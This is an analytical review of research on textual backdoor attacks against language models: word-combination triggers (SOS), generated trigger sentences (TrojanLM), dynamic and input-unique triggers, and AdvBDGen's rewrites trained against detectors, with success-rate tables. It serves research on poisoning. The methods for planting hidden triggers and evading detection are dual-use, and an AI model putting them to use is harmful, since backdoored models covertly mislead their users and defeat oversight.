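Step 3 produces three kinds of partial trigger: "friends" with "cinema", "friends" with "weekend", and "cinema" with "weekend". IMDB had about 23,000 training reviews. If half were negative, step 2 produces about 1,150 poisoned examples and step 3 about 6,900 partial-trigger examples, or six for each poisoned one.

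The partial-trigger examples have to come from every label. Suppose the attacker wants the trigger to produce positive labels but takes these examples only from negative reviews. Every training text with "friends" and "cinema" but no "weekend" would then be negative, and the model could lower its loss by treating that pair as a sign of a bad review. A glowing review with both words might then be classified as negative, which would be an accidental second backdoor. If the examples came only from positive reviews, the pair would predict a positive label, causing the false activation that the attacker wants to avoid. When the pair appears equally often with both labels, it has no predictive value, so the model has to rely on the rest of the review.

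Step 4 trains only the embeddings of the three keys. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so training changes 2,304 of BERT's about 110 million numbers. The other layers already combine the words in a text, and training adjusts the embeddings so that those layers respond to all three keys together. Yang and colleagues restricted training to the embeddings so that the model would learn from the presence of the keys and not from their random positions.

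According to the documentation for the code, lancopku's *SOS*, the restriction guarantees unchanged performance on clean test data. Strictly, this holds only for texts that contain none of the keys, because an innocent review with the word "friends" also uses the altered embedding. The effect was tiny on IMDB, where clean accuracy was 93.49% after the attack and 93.46% for the clean model, a difference of a few reviews out of 25,000.

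### How well the three-word rule worked

Yang and colleagues tested the SOS models with the same full sentences as before, which contained all the keys, and the same fragments, which contained only some of them.

| Dataset | ASR, three keys | Average FTR, three keys | ASR, four keys | Average FTR, four keys | Average FTR, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.66% | 8.35% | 95.50% | 9.92% | 63.85% |
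| Amazon | 99.98% | 4.11% | 99.32% | 4.31% | 55.23% |
| Yelp | 97.18% | 5.50% | 97.27% | 4.05% | 72.02% |
| Twitter | 99.97% | 8.89% | 99.97% | 9.83% | 88.00% |
| Jigsaw | 98.50% | 10.27% | 97.80% | 10.85% | 99.23% |

The combination was about as effective as the fixed sentence and set off the backdoor by accident far less often. Adding a fourth key brought no clear benefit, since the average FTR rose slightly on four datasets and fell on one.

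Much of the remaining FTR on IMDB is ordinary error that the clean model also makes. For the fragment whose only key was "friends", the SOS model produced the attacker's label in 10.60% of cases and the clean model in 6.90%. The rates were 7.44% and 5.77% for the "cinema" fragment, and 6.31% and 6.70% for the "weekend" fragment. On average, the SOS model's rate was less than two percentage points higher across these three single-key fragments.

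"Friends" has the highest of these rates and also stands out in the attention weights. When all three keys were present, the token that BERT uses for classification attended mainly to "friends". When any key was missing, that token's attention looked the same as in a clean model. Yang and colleagues compare the other two keys to catalysts. The attention pattern is consistent with a model that responds to the combination as a whole, though the heat maps again show only a correlation.

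The trigger also worked in different wordings, with an ASR between 95.66% and 95.80% for each of four sentences that contained the three keys in different orders. This is probably due to the random positions in training. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained their model on "James Bond" in that order, and "Bond James" had a much lower ASR. An attacker who wants the order not to matter has to vary it in the poisoned examples.

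Later fine-tuning was more of a problem. Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor with one dataset and then fine-tuned the whole model on clean data from another.

| Data used for the backdoor | Clean data used afterwards | ASR, three keys | Average FTR, three keys | ASR, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 94.23% | 8.01% | 96.06% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 40.21% | 9.16% | 96.01% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 99.94% | 8.90% | 99.97% |

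The combination survived in two cases and lost more than half its effect in the third, where the fixed sentence survived. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises one sentence more easily than several independent words. They also point out that Amazon has more film reviews than Yelp, which would make its backdoor better suited to IMDB. The keys also differed ("store" in the Amazon trigger, "food" in the Yelp one), so the three results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, compared a wider range of attacks and found that fine-tuning on large datasets could reduce ASR considerably. They concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how effective such attacks are.

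### How many partial triggers are there?

Each of n keys can be present or absent, which gives 2^n combinations. One of these has no keys and one has all of them, so the other 2^n − 2 are partial triggers. SOS trains on only the n partial triggers that are missing exactly one key.

| Keys | Partial combinations | Combinations with one key missing | Combinations left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
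| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 10 | 1,012 |

The number of training examples needed to cover every partial combination grows quickly with the number of keys. If each partial combination used 10% of the training reviews, as in SOS, three keys would require partial-trigger examples equal to 60% of the original dataset, and four keys would require 140%. Covering only the combinations with one key missing would require 30% and 40%.

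The shortcut of leaving smaller combinations out of training is safe if each key can only raise the score. Suppose "friends" and "cinema" together leave the score below zero. Removing "cinema" lowers it further, so training doesn't need to include "friends" alone. Combinations with one key missing are the closest to the complete trigger, so if such a model doesn't respond to any of them, it won't respond to smaller combinations either.

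A model with interactions offers no such assurance. With a third key c, consider this invented score:

score = −3 + 6(a + b + c) − 12(ab + ac + bc) + 24abc

This function equals +3 when all three keys are present and −3 for any two, so it fits every example in SOS training. But it also equals +3 for a single key, so one key alone would activate the backdoor. Real models may rarely learn anything so contrived, especially since BERT had trouble with "exclusive or", but only a test can rule it out.

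Yang and colleagues ran part of that test for three keys. The IMDB fragments included each key alone, and the rates for these stayed close to those of the clean model, although SOS training had never included single keys. The fragments also covered two of the three pairs, but not "cinema" with "weekend".

The tests with four keys had a larger gap. The fourth IMDB key was "watched", and all five fragments contained it along with one or two of the others. None of the fragments for any dataset contained just one of the four keys, so neither training nor testing covered single keys. The low FTR for four keys is therefore not direct evidence about single keys, which are the partial triggers people are most likely to write.

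### Choosing which near misses to train on

Equal numbers of examples are not always enough when one key is easier to learn than the other. This was true of the length-and-string trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. The first training set had 3,000 clean examples and 300 each for the string alone, the length alone, and both together, so there were again two partial-trigger examples for each poisoned one. The model still relied too much on the string, somewhat like the classifier with weights of 12 and 0.

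An exact length threshold is hard to learn because length changes gradually, and a text one token below the threshold looks almost the same to the model as one that meets it. After extra harmless examples near the threshold were added to the training data, "cf" in a short text produced the attacker's output hardly more often than in a clean model. In a related experiment with length as the only trigger, adding such examples also lowered the highest ASR, so a more exact condition can make the backdoor less reliable.

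Negative training also works for conditions that involve meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor that changes the views a model expresses only when the user both asks about policy and mentions having a federal role. If only one condition is met, the model answers normally. For the backdoors in this collection, about 5% of the training examples activate the hidden behaviour, and an equal share are near misses with ordinary answers. This one-to-one ratio compares with two to one in TrojanLM and about six to one in SOS on IMDB. Each backdoor is trained for as long as it needs, so the ratio alone doesn't show how hard the condition was to learn.

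When the keys belong in different parts of a prompt, a prompt can contain all of them but in the wrong places. Huang and colleagues found that they needed negative examples with misplaced keys as well as ones with missing keys.

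## How is a trigger sentence written to contain chosen words and fit its context?

For negative training, an attacker needs many sentences that contain all the keys and even more that contain only some of them. Zhang and colleagues set the share of poisoned data at 2.5%, which would mean about 4,000 sentences with the complete trigger for one of their training sets, which has roughly 160,000 comments. Each sentence has to read naturally and suit the comment around it. The researchers modified OpenAI's GPT-2 to write the sentences automatically.

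### Why GPT-2 alone has trouble

GPT-2 writes from left to right, one word at a time. As in the calculation of perplexity, the probability of a sentence of n words is a product:

P(w_1 … w_n) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_n | w_1 … w_(n−1))

Now suppose that the i-th word has to be "Bob". The probability of the sentence splits into two factors:

P(w_1 … w_n | w_i = Bob) = P(w_1 … w_(i−1) | w_i = Bob) × P(w_(i+1) … w_n | w_1 … w_(i−1), Bob)

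The first factor covers the words before "Bob", given that "Bob" will follow. GPT-2 cannot sample these directly because it learned to predict later words from earlier ones. The second factor covers the words after "Bob", which GPT-2 can write easily by continuing the text.

An attacker would rarely get a usable sentence by letting GPT-2 write freely and keeping only the sentences that contain both keys. If each key appeared independently in one sentence out of 10,000, only one sentence in 100 million would contain both. Forcing a key into a half-written sentence is quicker, but GPT-2 generated the preceding words without regard to the key, so "Bob" may appear where a name would be ungrammatical.

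Zhang and colleagues also considered altering an existing sentence, but it is hard to find one that suits both the keys and the surrounding text. They rejected text infilling, in which a model fills the blanks in a sentence, because the infilling methods of the time could not easily guarantee that the keys would appear.

### Giving the model the words in advance

Their solution keeps the left-to-right order but puts the keys in the input, before the sentence begins. If c is the neighbouring sentence and K is the set of keys, the model now computes:

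P(w_1 … w_n | c, K) = P(w_1 | c, K) × P(w_2 | c, K, w_1) × … × P(w_n | c, K, w_1 … w_(n−1))

Every word, including the first, now depends on the keywords, but GPT-2 still has to learn how to use them. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 2 million pairs of adjacent sentences from WebText, a large collection of web pages. They randomly marked one sentence in each pair as the context and the other as the target, then picked two to five words of the target as keywords. GPT-2 learned to produce the target from the context and the keywords. Each target was a real sentence that already contained its keywords and appeared next to its context, so nobody had to write training examples.

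In the target, a numbered placeholder replaces each keyword. The researchers call the result a context-aware generative model. Their example with Alice and Bob works like this:

1. The context is "The new TV series is so popular on Netflix." Special markers show where it starts and ends.
2. The keys follow, each with a number. "Bob" is number 1 and "Alice" is number 2.
3. A separator marks the end of the input, and the model starts writing.
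4. It writes placeholder 2, then "'s boyfriend", then placeholder 1, then "is a great fit for this series."
5. A program replaces the placeholders with the keys, which gives "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series."

Because the placeholders are numbered, the keys can appear in a different order from the input. The model only sets each key's position, and the program then inserts the key in the exact form required. If an attempt fails, the program runs the model again. It also samples the words with some randomness, so the same keys can produce many different sentences. This example appears in the paper both as a training example and as an output, so it illustrates the format but doesn't show how well the model handles new requests.

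The model uses only one neighbouring sentence as context, even when the trigger sentence goes in the middle of a comment. It can write the trigger to come before or after that neighbour, because either sentence of a training pair could be the target. Zhang and colleagues judged a two-sided context too restrictive, since the trigger would have to follow from one sentence, lead into another and still contain two unrelated keywords. Using one side lets the model handle more combinations of keywords and context, but the trigger may not fit the text on the other side.

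The published examples vary in quality. "This is a good window to turn things around" is good English, though it has little to do with the song title it precedes. In an article about American football, a team executive talks about his team's white uniforms. Given the keys "clear" and "potato", GPT-2 added another quotation, "We're not going to get clear until we see the potato in the uniform". For "frozen" and "forest", in a text about eye damage, it wrote that a solar eclipse "is when a massive of frozen light falls over the forest". In both sentences, GPT-2 matched the topic and even the style of the preceding text, but it was less able to combine two arbitrary words meaningfully, and a reader who thinks about what the sentences mean will probably notice.

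### How well the generated sentences worked

The researchers chose 12 triggers by hand and tested them on three tasks. The triggers were four single nouns, four noun-verb pairs, and four noun-adjective pairs.

The first task was toxic comment detection, using 223,549 Wikipedia comments. The attacker wanted the model to classify harmless comments as toxic, or toxic ones as harmless. The second was question answering, where the model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph from SQuAD 1.1, a standard set of about 100,000 questions. The attack succeeded if the model picked an answer from inside the trigger sentence. The third was text completion, where the attacker wanted GPT-2 to produce abusive language when it continued a prompt.

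The table gives the ASR after the user's own training. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for partial retraining and the second is for full retraining. Partial retraining leaves the language model as the attacker released it or, in text completion, changes only part of the system. Question answering has only the figure for full retraining.

| Task | Model | Single noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
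|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to toxic | BERT | 99.3% / 95.5% | 94.8% / 91.8% | 94.5% / 91.8% |
| Harmless to toxic | XLNet | 90.8% / 88.5% | 90.7% / 86.3% | 90.5% / 86.5% |
| Toxic to harmless | BERT | 98.5% / 96.3% | 96.8% / 96.5% | 97.3% / 97.0% |
| Toxic to harmless | XLNet | 96.8% / 96.3% | 96.3% / 96.3% | 95.8% / 95.8% |
| Question answering | BERT | 83.0% | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Question answering | XLNet | 78.8% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
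| Text completion | GPT-2 | 97.0% / 73.7% | 94.9% / 78.8% | 94.0% / 79.8% |

The backdoors hardly changed performance on text without triggers. The probability that a classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 0.984 for the clean models and 0.979–0.983 for the backdoored ones. In question answering, the backdoored BERT models gave exactly the right answer 79.3–79.6% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the clean model. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.75 to at most 9.88.

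The ASR figures lack a baseline because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the attacker's output on inputs that contain the same added sentences.

### Why text completion lost more

Full retraining lowered the attack's success rate by at most about four percentage points in comment detection, but by 14 to 23 points in text completion. The largest drop was for single-noun triggers, from 97.0% to 73.7%.

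The training data may explain this, though nobody has tested this explanation. The user retrained GPT-2 on 100,000 sections of ordinary web text. Some sections would contain nouns like "shuttle" or "cage" followed by harmless sentences, which would weaken the link between those nouns and abuse. Far fewer would contain both "frozen" and "forest", so retraining would weaken the link between such pairs and abuse less. Retraining also made GPT-2 less abusive in general. On clean prompts, the single-noun model's rate of toxic responses fell from 3.4% to 0.4%.

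To make the poisoned examples for this task, Zhang and colleagues inserted a trigger sentence into a section of web text and added an abusive sentence one to three sentences later. They found this gap critical to the attack. They counted a response as toxic if a separate classifier flagged any sentence in it. Human raters who checked 40 responses called 93% of the flagged ones toxic and 2% of the others, so the automatic counts seem sound.

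### Less control and less knowledge

Most of these results assume a supplier who trains the language model and releases it. In another text-completion test, the researchers instead mixed 2.5% poisoned sections into the user's training data, as a contributor might. The ASR was 82–89% when the user trained part of the model and 60–73% when the user trained all of it. The attack is clearly weaker than when the supplier trains the model, but these results show that the generated sentences can work without the special training procedure.

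A supplier who plants a backdoor may not have data from the user's task. Backdoors planted with Twitter posts still worked on Wikipedia comments 90–97% of the time. In question answering, a backdoor planted with news articles worked on SQuAD 96–98% of the time, but the share of clean questions answered exactly right fell to 58–59%, low enough that many users would reject the model. Without a clean model trained on the same articles, we can't tell how much of that drop comes from the backdoor rather than the change in training text.

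The supplier may also not know which task the user has in mind. When the researchers prepared one BERT model for both question answering and toxic comment detection, the attack success rate was 93–97% on question answering but only 44–50% for getting harmless comments classified as toxic. For getting toxic comments classified as harmless, two kinds of trigger reached 97% and the noun-verb pairs reached 53%.

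### Does the sentence help, compared with loose words?

Writing a sentence takes much more work than inserting the keys into a text at random. Zhang and colleagues also tried random insertion, using BERT for comments and questions and GPT-2 for text completion. Each cell below gives the ASR with random insertion, then the ASR with generated sentences.

| Task and retraining | Single noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
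|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to toxic, partial | 49.0% / 99.3% | 93.0% / 94.8% | 82.3% / 94.5% |
| Toxic to harmless, partial | 71.0% / 98.5% | 96.8% / 96.8% | 97.8% / 97.3% |
| Question answering, full | 72.2% / 83.0% | 70.2% / 92.5% | 69.4% / 87.9% |
| Text completion, partial | 86.0% / 97.0% | 89.6% / 94.9% | 89.8% / 94.0% |
| Text completion, full | 47.3% / 73.7% | 60.1% / 78.8% | 69.9% / 79.8% |

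Putting the trigger words in a sentence doubled the ASR for single nouns when the aim was to make harmless comments look toxic. It did not help pairs meant to make toxic comments look harmless. Noun-verb pairs reached 96.8% with or without the sentence, and noun-adjective pairs did half a percentage point better as loose words, a difference too small to matter in a test on 800 inputs. In text completion, the sentence helped most after full retraining, where the random words lost more of their effect.

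Zhang and colleagues suggest that a whole sentence amplifies the pattern the model has to learn. That would explain the results for single nouns, since one word in a long comment is a weak signal. But clean comments contain no sentences from this generator, so a model could partly learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the word "Alice". Negative training guards against this for word pairs, because the same generator produces the partial-trigger sentences. Single nouns have no partial triggers, so a fair test would add generated sentences without the noun and count how many still activate the backdoor.

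The comparison for pairs is also hard to interpret, because the researchers give two descriptions of random insertion that seem to conflict. They first say it follows the same pipeline as TrojanLM, which would include negative training. Later, when discussing defences, they say it adds the keys without accounting for the logical relationship between them. If the random version had no negative training, it could reach a high ASR with a looser rule that responds to either word, and the tie at 96.8% would hide a difference in accidental activation.

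Results are also hard to compare for question answering, where an attack succeeds if the model's answer comes from inside the trigger sentence. The researchers don't explain what counts as success when the trigger is loose words, which don't form a sentence, so the gap of 11 to 22 points may partly reflect different definitions of success.

### What human raters made of the sentences

A trigger sentence is meant to get past human readers, but ASR only measures whether it works on the model. Zhang and colleagues recruited 70 workers in the United States through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform to rate sentences from 1 to 5. They used 20 pairs of adjacent web sentences, with the first sentence of each pair as context. For the second, raters judged the original, a randomly edited version, a free continuation by GPT-2, or a sentence by the context-aware model.

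| Second sentence | Fluency | Fit with the context |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.77 | 2.98 |
| Original with random edits | 2.81 | not rated |
| Free continuation by GPT-2 | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| Context-aware model | 3.84 | 3.54 |

The context-aware model scored slightly higher than the original human-written sentences on fluency and much higher on fit. The reported advantage on fit is 0.44, but the averages differ by 0.56. GPT-2's free continuations also beat the originals. Raters probably rewarded sentences that repeated the topic, which isn't quite the same as looking natural in a text. A language model tends to stay on the subject, whereas a sentence on the web often moves on to something new.

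Each average is based on 20 sentences with at least 20 ratings apiece, and the scores had standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.5 points. If all 400 ratings were independent, the 95% margin of error would be roughly ±0.16 for the difference in fluency and ±0.20 for the difference in fit. But 20 ratings of one sentence give little information about other sentences. If only the number of sentences counted, the margins would be about ±0.73 and ±0.87. The actual margins are somewhere between these two sets of values.

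On either calculation, the fluency advantage of 0.07 is too small to show a real difference, and the model's sentences could be somewhat less fluent than human ones. The advantage in fit is convincing on the first calculation but uncertain on the second. The lead of about one point over the randomly edited sentences is convincing on both, so the study supports the claim that generated sentences read better than text with random changes.

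The test is much weaker evidence about the attack itself, because it used easier keys. The researchers gave the model two to four words from the original second sentence, so the words already fit the context. An attacker might instead want words that don't fit, such as "clear" and "potato" in an article about football, and nobody rated the fluency of sentences like that.

A second study did use trigger sentences from the attacks. Eighty workers saw comments and paragraphs with the added sentence underlined, and judged whether the original answer was right with and without that sentence. Their judgment changed in 16% of cases for toxic comments and 21% for questions. Zhang and colleagues describe both figures as below 20% and conclude that the sentences have a limited effect on human judgment.

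Even 16% is large enough to affect the results on comments. If a trigger sentence makes a harmless comment sound abusive to people, a classifier that labels the comment toxic may be right, but the test would still count this as a successful attack. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because workers may also have changed their answers in the other direction or been inconsistent. It also can't show whether people would notice a trigger sentence, since the workers saw it underlined. A better test would be to hide the sentence in a comment and ask readers to find anything that looks out of place.

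### The same task for newer models

Few attackers would now need to train a generator, because they can ask a modern chatbot for a sentence that contains the chosen words. Most earlier methods for making small models such as GPT-2 use given words changed how the model picks each token, according to the review in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025).

By 2024 the largest models were good at writing sentences that contain chosen words, but smaller ones were not. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) tested models on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a sensible sentence containing a few everyday words. GPT-4 succeeded 95% of the time, GPT-3.5 91%, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 63%.

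*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) made the task harder by also fixing the order of the words. It tested 36 models on 192 sets of four words, each in all 24 possible orders. Word coverage was 98.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 96.7% for GPT-4o, but even the best model followed the required order only about 75% of the time. Order errors hardly matter to an attacker whose trigger works in any order. The scoring accepted other forms of a word, such as "catches" for "catch", which might not activate a backdoor. A program can check for the exact word and prompt the model again if it is missing.

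Giving a model many instructions at once can make it miss some of them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5, between one and 12 instructions for the same text. With eight instructions, the models followed all of them only 5.7% of the time. They followed the instruction to include certain words more reliably than most, with a success rate of 80.1%. A trigger sentence has to meet only a few requirements, so this problem should seldom affect it. However, her automatic checks don't cover fluency or fit with a neighbouring sentence.

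Models may also be better at preparing for a later word than the equation for GPT-2 suggests. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), they found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" inside the model before it began writing the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it.

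Not every model works this way. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers changed the rhyme that Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters represented at the end of the first line. The models then ended the second line with the new rhyme, but the words before it didn't lead up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that several smaller open models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. Writing a trigger sentence should be easier than any of these tests, because the prompt supplies the required words.

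An attacker can make the job easier still by letting the model choose the trigger. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent proposes a phrase that suits a given topic, writes poisoned examples around it, and then keeps, revises or discards each one, with at most three rounds of revision. An attack with 100 poisoned examples cost about two cents in language model calls and took about 21 minutes, including training the backdoored model. When GPT-4 checked for suspicious prompts, it flagged only 5–8% of the agent's but nearly all of those with a crudely inserted string.

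The agent can pick a phrase that already belongs to the topic, so it never has to fit a word like "potato" into a football article. One of its triggers was "fast food", which made the model recommend McDonald's. But people who ask about restaurants often write "fast food", so it has the same drawback as "screenplay".

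## Can a generated sentence be a trigger without any fixed word?

A classifier can learn to respond to generated sentences that share no words, if the sentences differ from human writing in a way the classifier can detect. In the design by Li and colleagues, every poisoned example ends with a different machine-written continuation, so a defender has no fixed list of triggers to look for.

These sentences could still have several features in common. The generator may use certain words or phrases more often than people do. It favours likely words, so its sentences may be unusually predictable. It may drift off the topic, or stick to it more closely than a person would. The trigger sentence also always comes at the end and makes the text longer. An attacker wouldn't want the model to rely on position or length, because any comment with an extra closing sentence could then activate the backdoor.

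### A limit on how natural the trigger can be

Let G be the distribution of texts that end with a generated sentence, and H the distribution of the same kind of texts with a human-written ending. Whatever rule the model learns,

ASR − FTR ≤ TV(G, H)

FTR here is the share of texts with a human-written ending for which the model still produces the attacker's output. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that G and H assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

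An attacker who wants an ASR of 97% and an FTR of 1% therefore needs a distance of at least 0.96. The backdoored model is then itself a detector that catches 97% of the trigger sentences while flagging only 1% of the human ones. A trigger of this kind therefore can't be both reliable and statistically identical to human writing, though it can fool human readers, who miss many statistical differences.

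### The dynamic sentence attack

Li and colleagues used two generators for their dynamic sentence attack. One was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, which they trained on a small amount of text from the task. The other was PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards a chosen topic without retraining it.

The attacks aimed to make a toxic comment detector label toxic comments as harmless and an English-French translator add a sentence advertising election information on a website. In question answering, the generated text was the question itself, and the attack aimed to make the model answer from a sentence about apples that the attacker had planted in the accompanying paragraph.

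| Task | Generator | Poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | LSTM | 292 (1%) | 99.4% |
| Toxic comments | PPLM | 876 (3%) | 97% |
| Translation | LSTM | about 82,000 (0.2%) | over 92% |
| Translation | PPLM | about 196,000 (0.48%) | over 95% |
| Question answering | LSTM | 50 (0.05%) | 88.7–91.0% |
| Question answering | PPLM | 421 (0.5%) | 91.1–92.2% |

Normal performance hardly changed. The probability that the comment detector scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 0.947 with either generator, compared with 0.948 for the clean model. In question answering, the backdoored models in the table gave exactly the right answer 78.7–80.6% of the time, and the clean model 79.7%. (The 27 poisoned examples in the paper's abstract belong to a different attack, which replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.)

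The translation training set had about 41 million sentence pairs, so even these small percentages required the attacker to plant tens of thousands of pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a few hundred would be enough.

PPLM generated more natural questions than the LSTM, but they were a weaker trigger. With 0.5% of the question-answering data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was over 98% with the LSTM and about 92% with PPLM. One of the LSTM's published questions is "Where he was used?", which a model can recognise by its bad grammar alone. PPLM's example, "Who was the first to sign the capitulation?", could have been written by a person.

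### Which feature did the model learn?

Li and colleagues tested some of the possible explanations on toxic comments and only took measurements for others.

| Possible feature | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the sentence | Trained on seven topics, tested on two others | ASR of 97% with PPLM |
| Position, extra text or topic drift | Added unrelated human-written sentences at the end | ASR of 38%, compared with 99% for the LSTM |
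| Length | Compared average lengths | 20.9 words for the LSTM, 17.3 for PPLM, 18.9 for the original comments |
| Repeated phrases | Counted how many phrases were unique | Usually fewer in generated text, but more than in the original toxic comments |
| Predictability | Compared average perplexity | The generators differed from each other, with PPLM lowest |

In the most informative test, the researchers added human-written sentences, drawn at random from 9,571 comments, to 1% of the training examples. The sentences always came at the end and were unrelated to the text before them, but the model still had trouble learning the trigger at this poisoning rate. When the researchers drew from only 100 sentences, the ASR rose to 98%. Each sentence then appeared about three times in the 292 poisoned examples, so the model could memorise them.

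However, this test used the LSTM for comparison, and the LSTM often repeated itself. One of its sentences contains "i am not sure what you are doing" twice in a row. The test shows that a classifier can find the pattern a clumsy generator leaves. A matching test with PPLM would give better evidence about fluent sentences.

The role of predictability is unclear. The quality of the LSTM's sentences depends on how many candidates it keeps while generating them. On toxic comments, the ASR was highest when it kept only one. Li and colleagues attribute this to worse fluency and higher perplexity, though they also say that the LSTM's sentences have low perplexity on average. In translation, keeping ten candidates worked better than keeping one. Testing whether perplexity matters would require varying it while holding the generator's other properties fixed.

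They leave style for future work. Style is the most plausible remaining explanation, but it covers many small differences in word choice and order, and no experiment has identified which ones the model uses.

### Sentences that work for only one text

If a model has learned a generator's style, a sentence written for one text should also work as a trigger in another. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested this and tried to prevent it in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023). They call their attack NURA.

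GPT-2 again continues each text, but it now trains together with a BERT classifier. Training rewards GPT-2 for sentences that help the classifier separate poisoned texts from clean ones. A penalty keeps its word probabilities close to those of the original GPT-2, so the sentences remain fluent.

For negative training, Zhou and colleagues also add cross-trigger examples, each of which combines a text with a sentence generated for a different text and keeps the correct label. The model has to learn that a generated sentence is a trigger only if it fits the text before it. In effect, the trigger combines the generator's style with a match to the context, so it doesn't depend on any fixed word.

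The researchers tested the attack on news topics (AG's News), single-sentence film reviews (SST-2) and offensive posts (OLID). "Accuracy with a borrowed sentence" is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly after they add another text's trigger sentence.

| Dataset and training | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a borrowed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, without cross-trigger examples | 97.83% | 91.80% | 44.77% |
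| News, with them | 94.32% | 92.25% | 91.29% |
| Film reviews, without cross-trigger examples | 99.45% | 90.55% | 52.49% |
| Film reviews, with them | 93.79% | 88.13% | 88.90% |
| Offensive posts, without cross-trigger examples | 99.06% | 83.21% | 75.93% |
| Offensive posts, with them | 94.16% | 83.48% | 82.12% |

About half of the film reviews already had the attacker's label, so a backdoor that went off every time would still leave the model with 49.94% accuracy. The measured 52.49% is only slightly higher. If the model got all the reviews with that label right, borrowed sentences flipped about 95% of the others. Without negative training, the model had learned to respond to nearly any sentence from this generator.

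Cross-trigger examples almost eliminated the problem but lowered ASR by 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points. This comparison keeps the type of trigger the same, unlike TrojanLM's comparison of single nouns with word pairs, so it is better evidence that negative training makes a backdoor less reliable. Clean accuracy on film reviews also fell to 88.13%, compared with 91.37% for a model without a backdoor.

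The training data still has no reviews with a fitting second sentence written by a person, because clean SST-2 reviews are single sentences and the second sentence in a cross-trigger example never fits the first. The model might therefore have learned to respond to any second sentence that stays on the subject, and the borrowed-sentence test wouldn't reveal this.

Adding the trigger makes the texts more predictable. Average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, fell from 106.57 to 73.7 for news, from 359.14 to 139.51 for film reviews, and from 2,270.29 to 301.99 for offensive posts. A filter that removes high-perplexity texts would therefore tend to keep the poisoned ones. But GPT-2 also generated the trigger sentences, so their perplexity under GPT-2 is naturally low, and measuring with another model might give a less favourable result.

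Zhou and colleagues say that the attacker can poison all or part of the training set, but they give no poisoning rate. Their method also trains the generator and classifier together, so the results apply to a supplier and don't show what a contributor with a small share of the data could achieve.

### Training a generator against two detectors

A newer approach rewrites the whole prompt instead of adding a sentence. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) attacks the stage of training in which a chatbot learns from people's preferences between two answers. The attacker rewrites a prompt and swaps the labels, so the harmful answer appears to be preferred. The chatbot should then give harmful answers to rewritten prompts and behave normally otherwise.

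The rewrites come from a language model that trains alongside two detectors, which learn to tell rewritten prompts from originals. The strong detector is the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, and the weak one is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. For each prompt, the generator writes two versions and learns to prefer the one with the higher score:

score = similarity to the original − α × strong detector's error + β × weak detector's error

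The constants α and β set the weight of each part. The paper prints the two signs reversed, which contradicts its stated aim. The generator does best when it keeps the meaning of the prompt and leaves a pattern that the strong detector can find but the weak one can't.

With a single detector, the generator put the same short phrase in front of every prompt. A fixed string is the easiest signal to produce and detect, so training produces one unless fixed strings are penalised. The weak detector adds that penalty because it learns simple patterns quickly. It eventually learns complex patterns too, so the researchers use the generator from the point in training where the gap between the detectors is large.

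Generated triggers are more varied, but they may still contain fixed words. One version of the generator adds an opening phrase that refers to something in the prompt, and the published phrases for harmful answers all begin with "to". Another version writes informal paraphrases, and all three published examples mention a friend. A defender who compared enough poisoned prompts might notice either pattern.

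The word "to" was not enough by itself. In a test on one prompt about managing employees, the backdoor still worked when the researchers replaced the noun in the phrase with another that suited the prompt. It failed with "cars", which was unrelated to the prompt, and with phrases that described an action. The model seems to have learned a kind of phrase, although one prompt is little evidence.

This trigger was harder to plant than a fixed sentence.

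| Share of about 75,000 training examples poisoned | ASR, fixed sentence | ASR, generated rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% | 63% | 57% |

Pathmanathan and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair at 5% but not at 1%. The attacker gains flexibility. When the researchers sampled 100 new rewrites for each test prompt, 40–60% of them also worked on average, compared with 10–20% for ordinary paraphrases in an informal style. A defender who finds one rewrite has therefore not found the whole trigger. Even retraining on 1,000 known triggers with good answers weakened this backdoor less than it weakened one with a fixed sentence.

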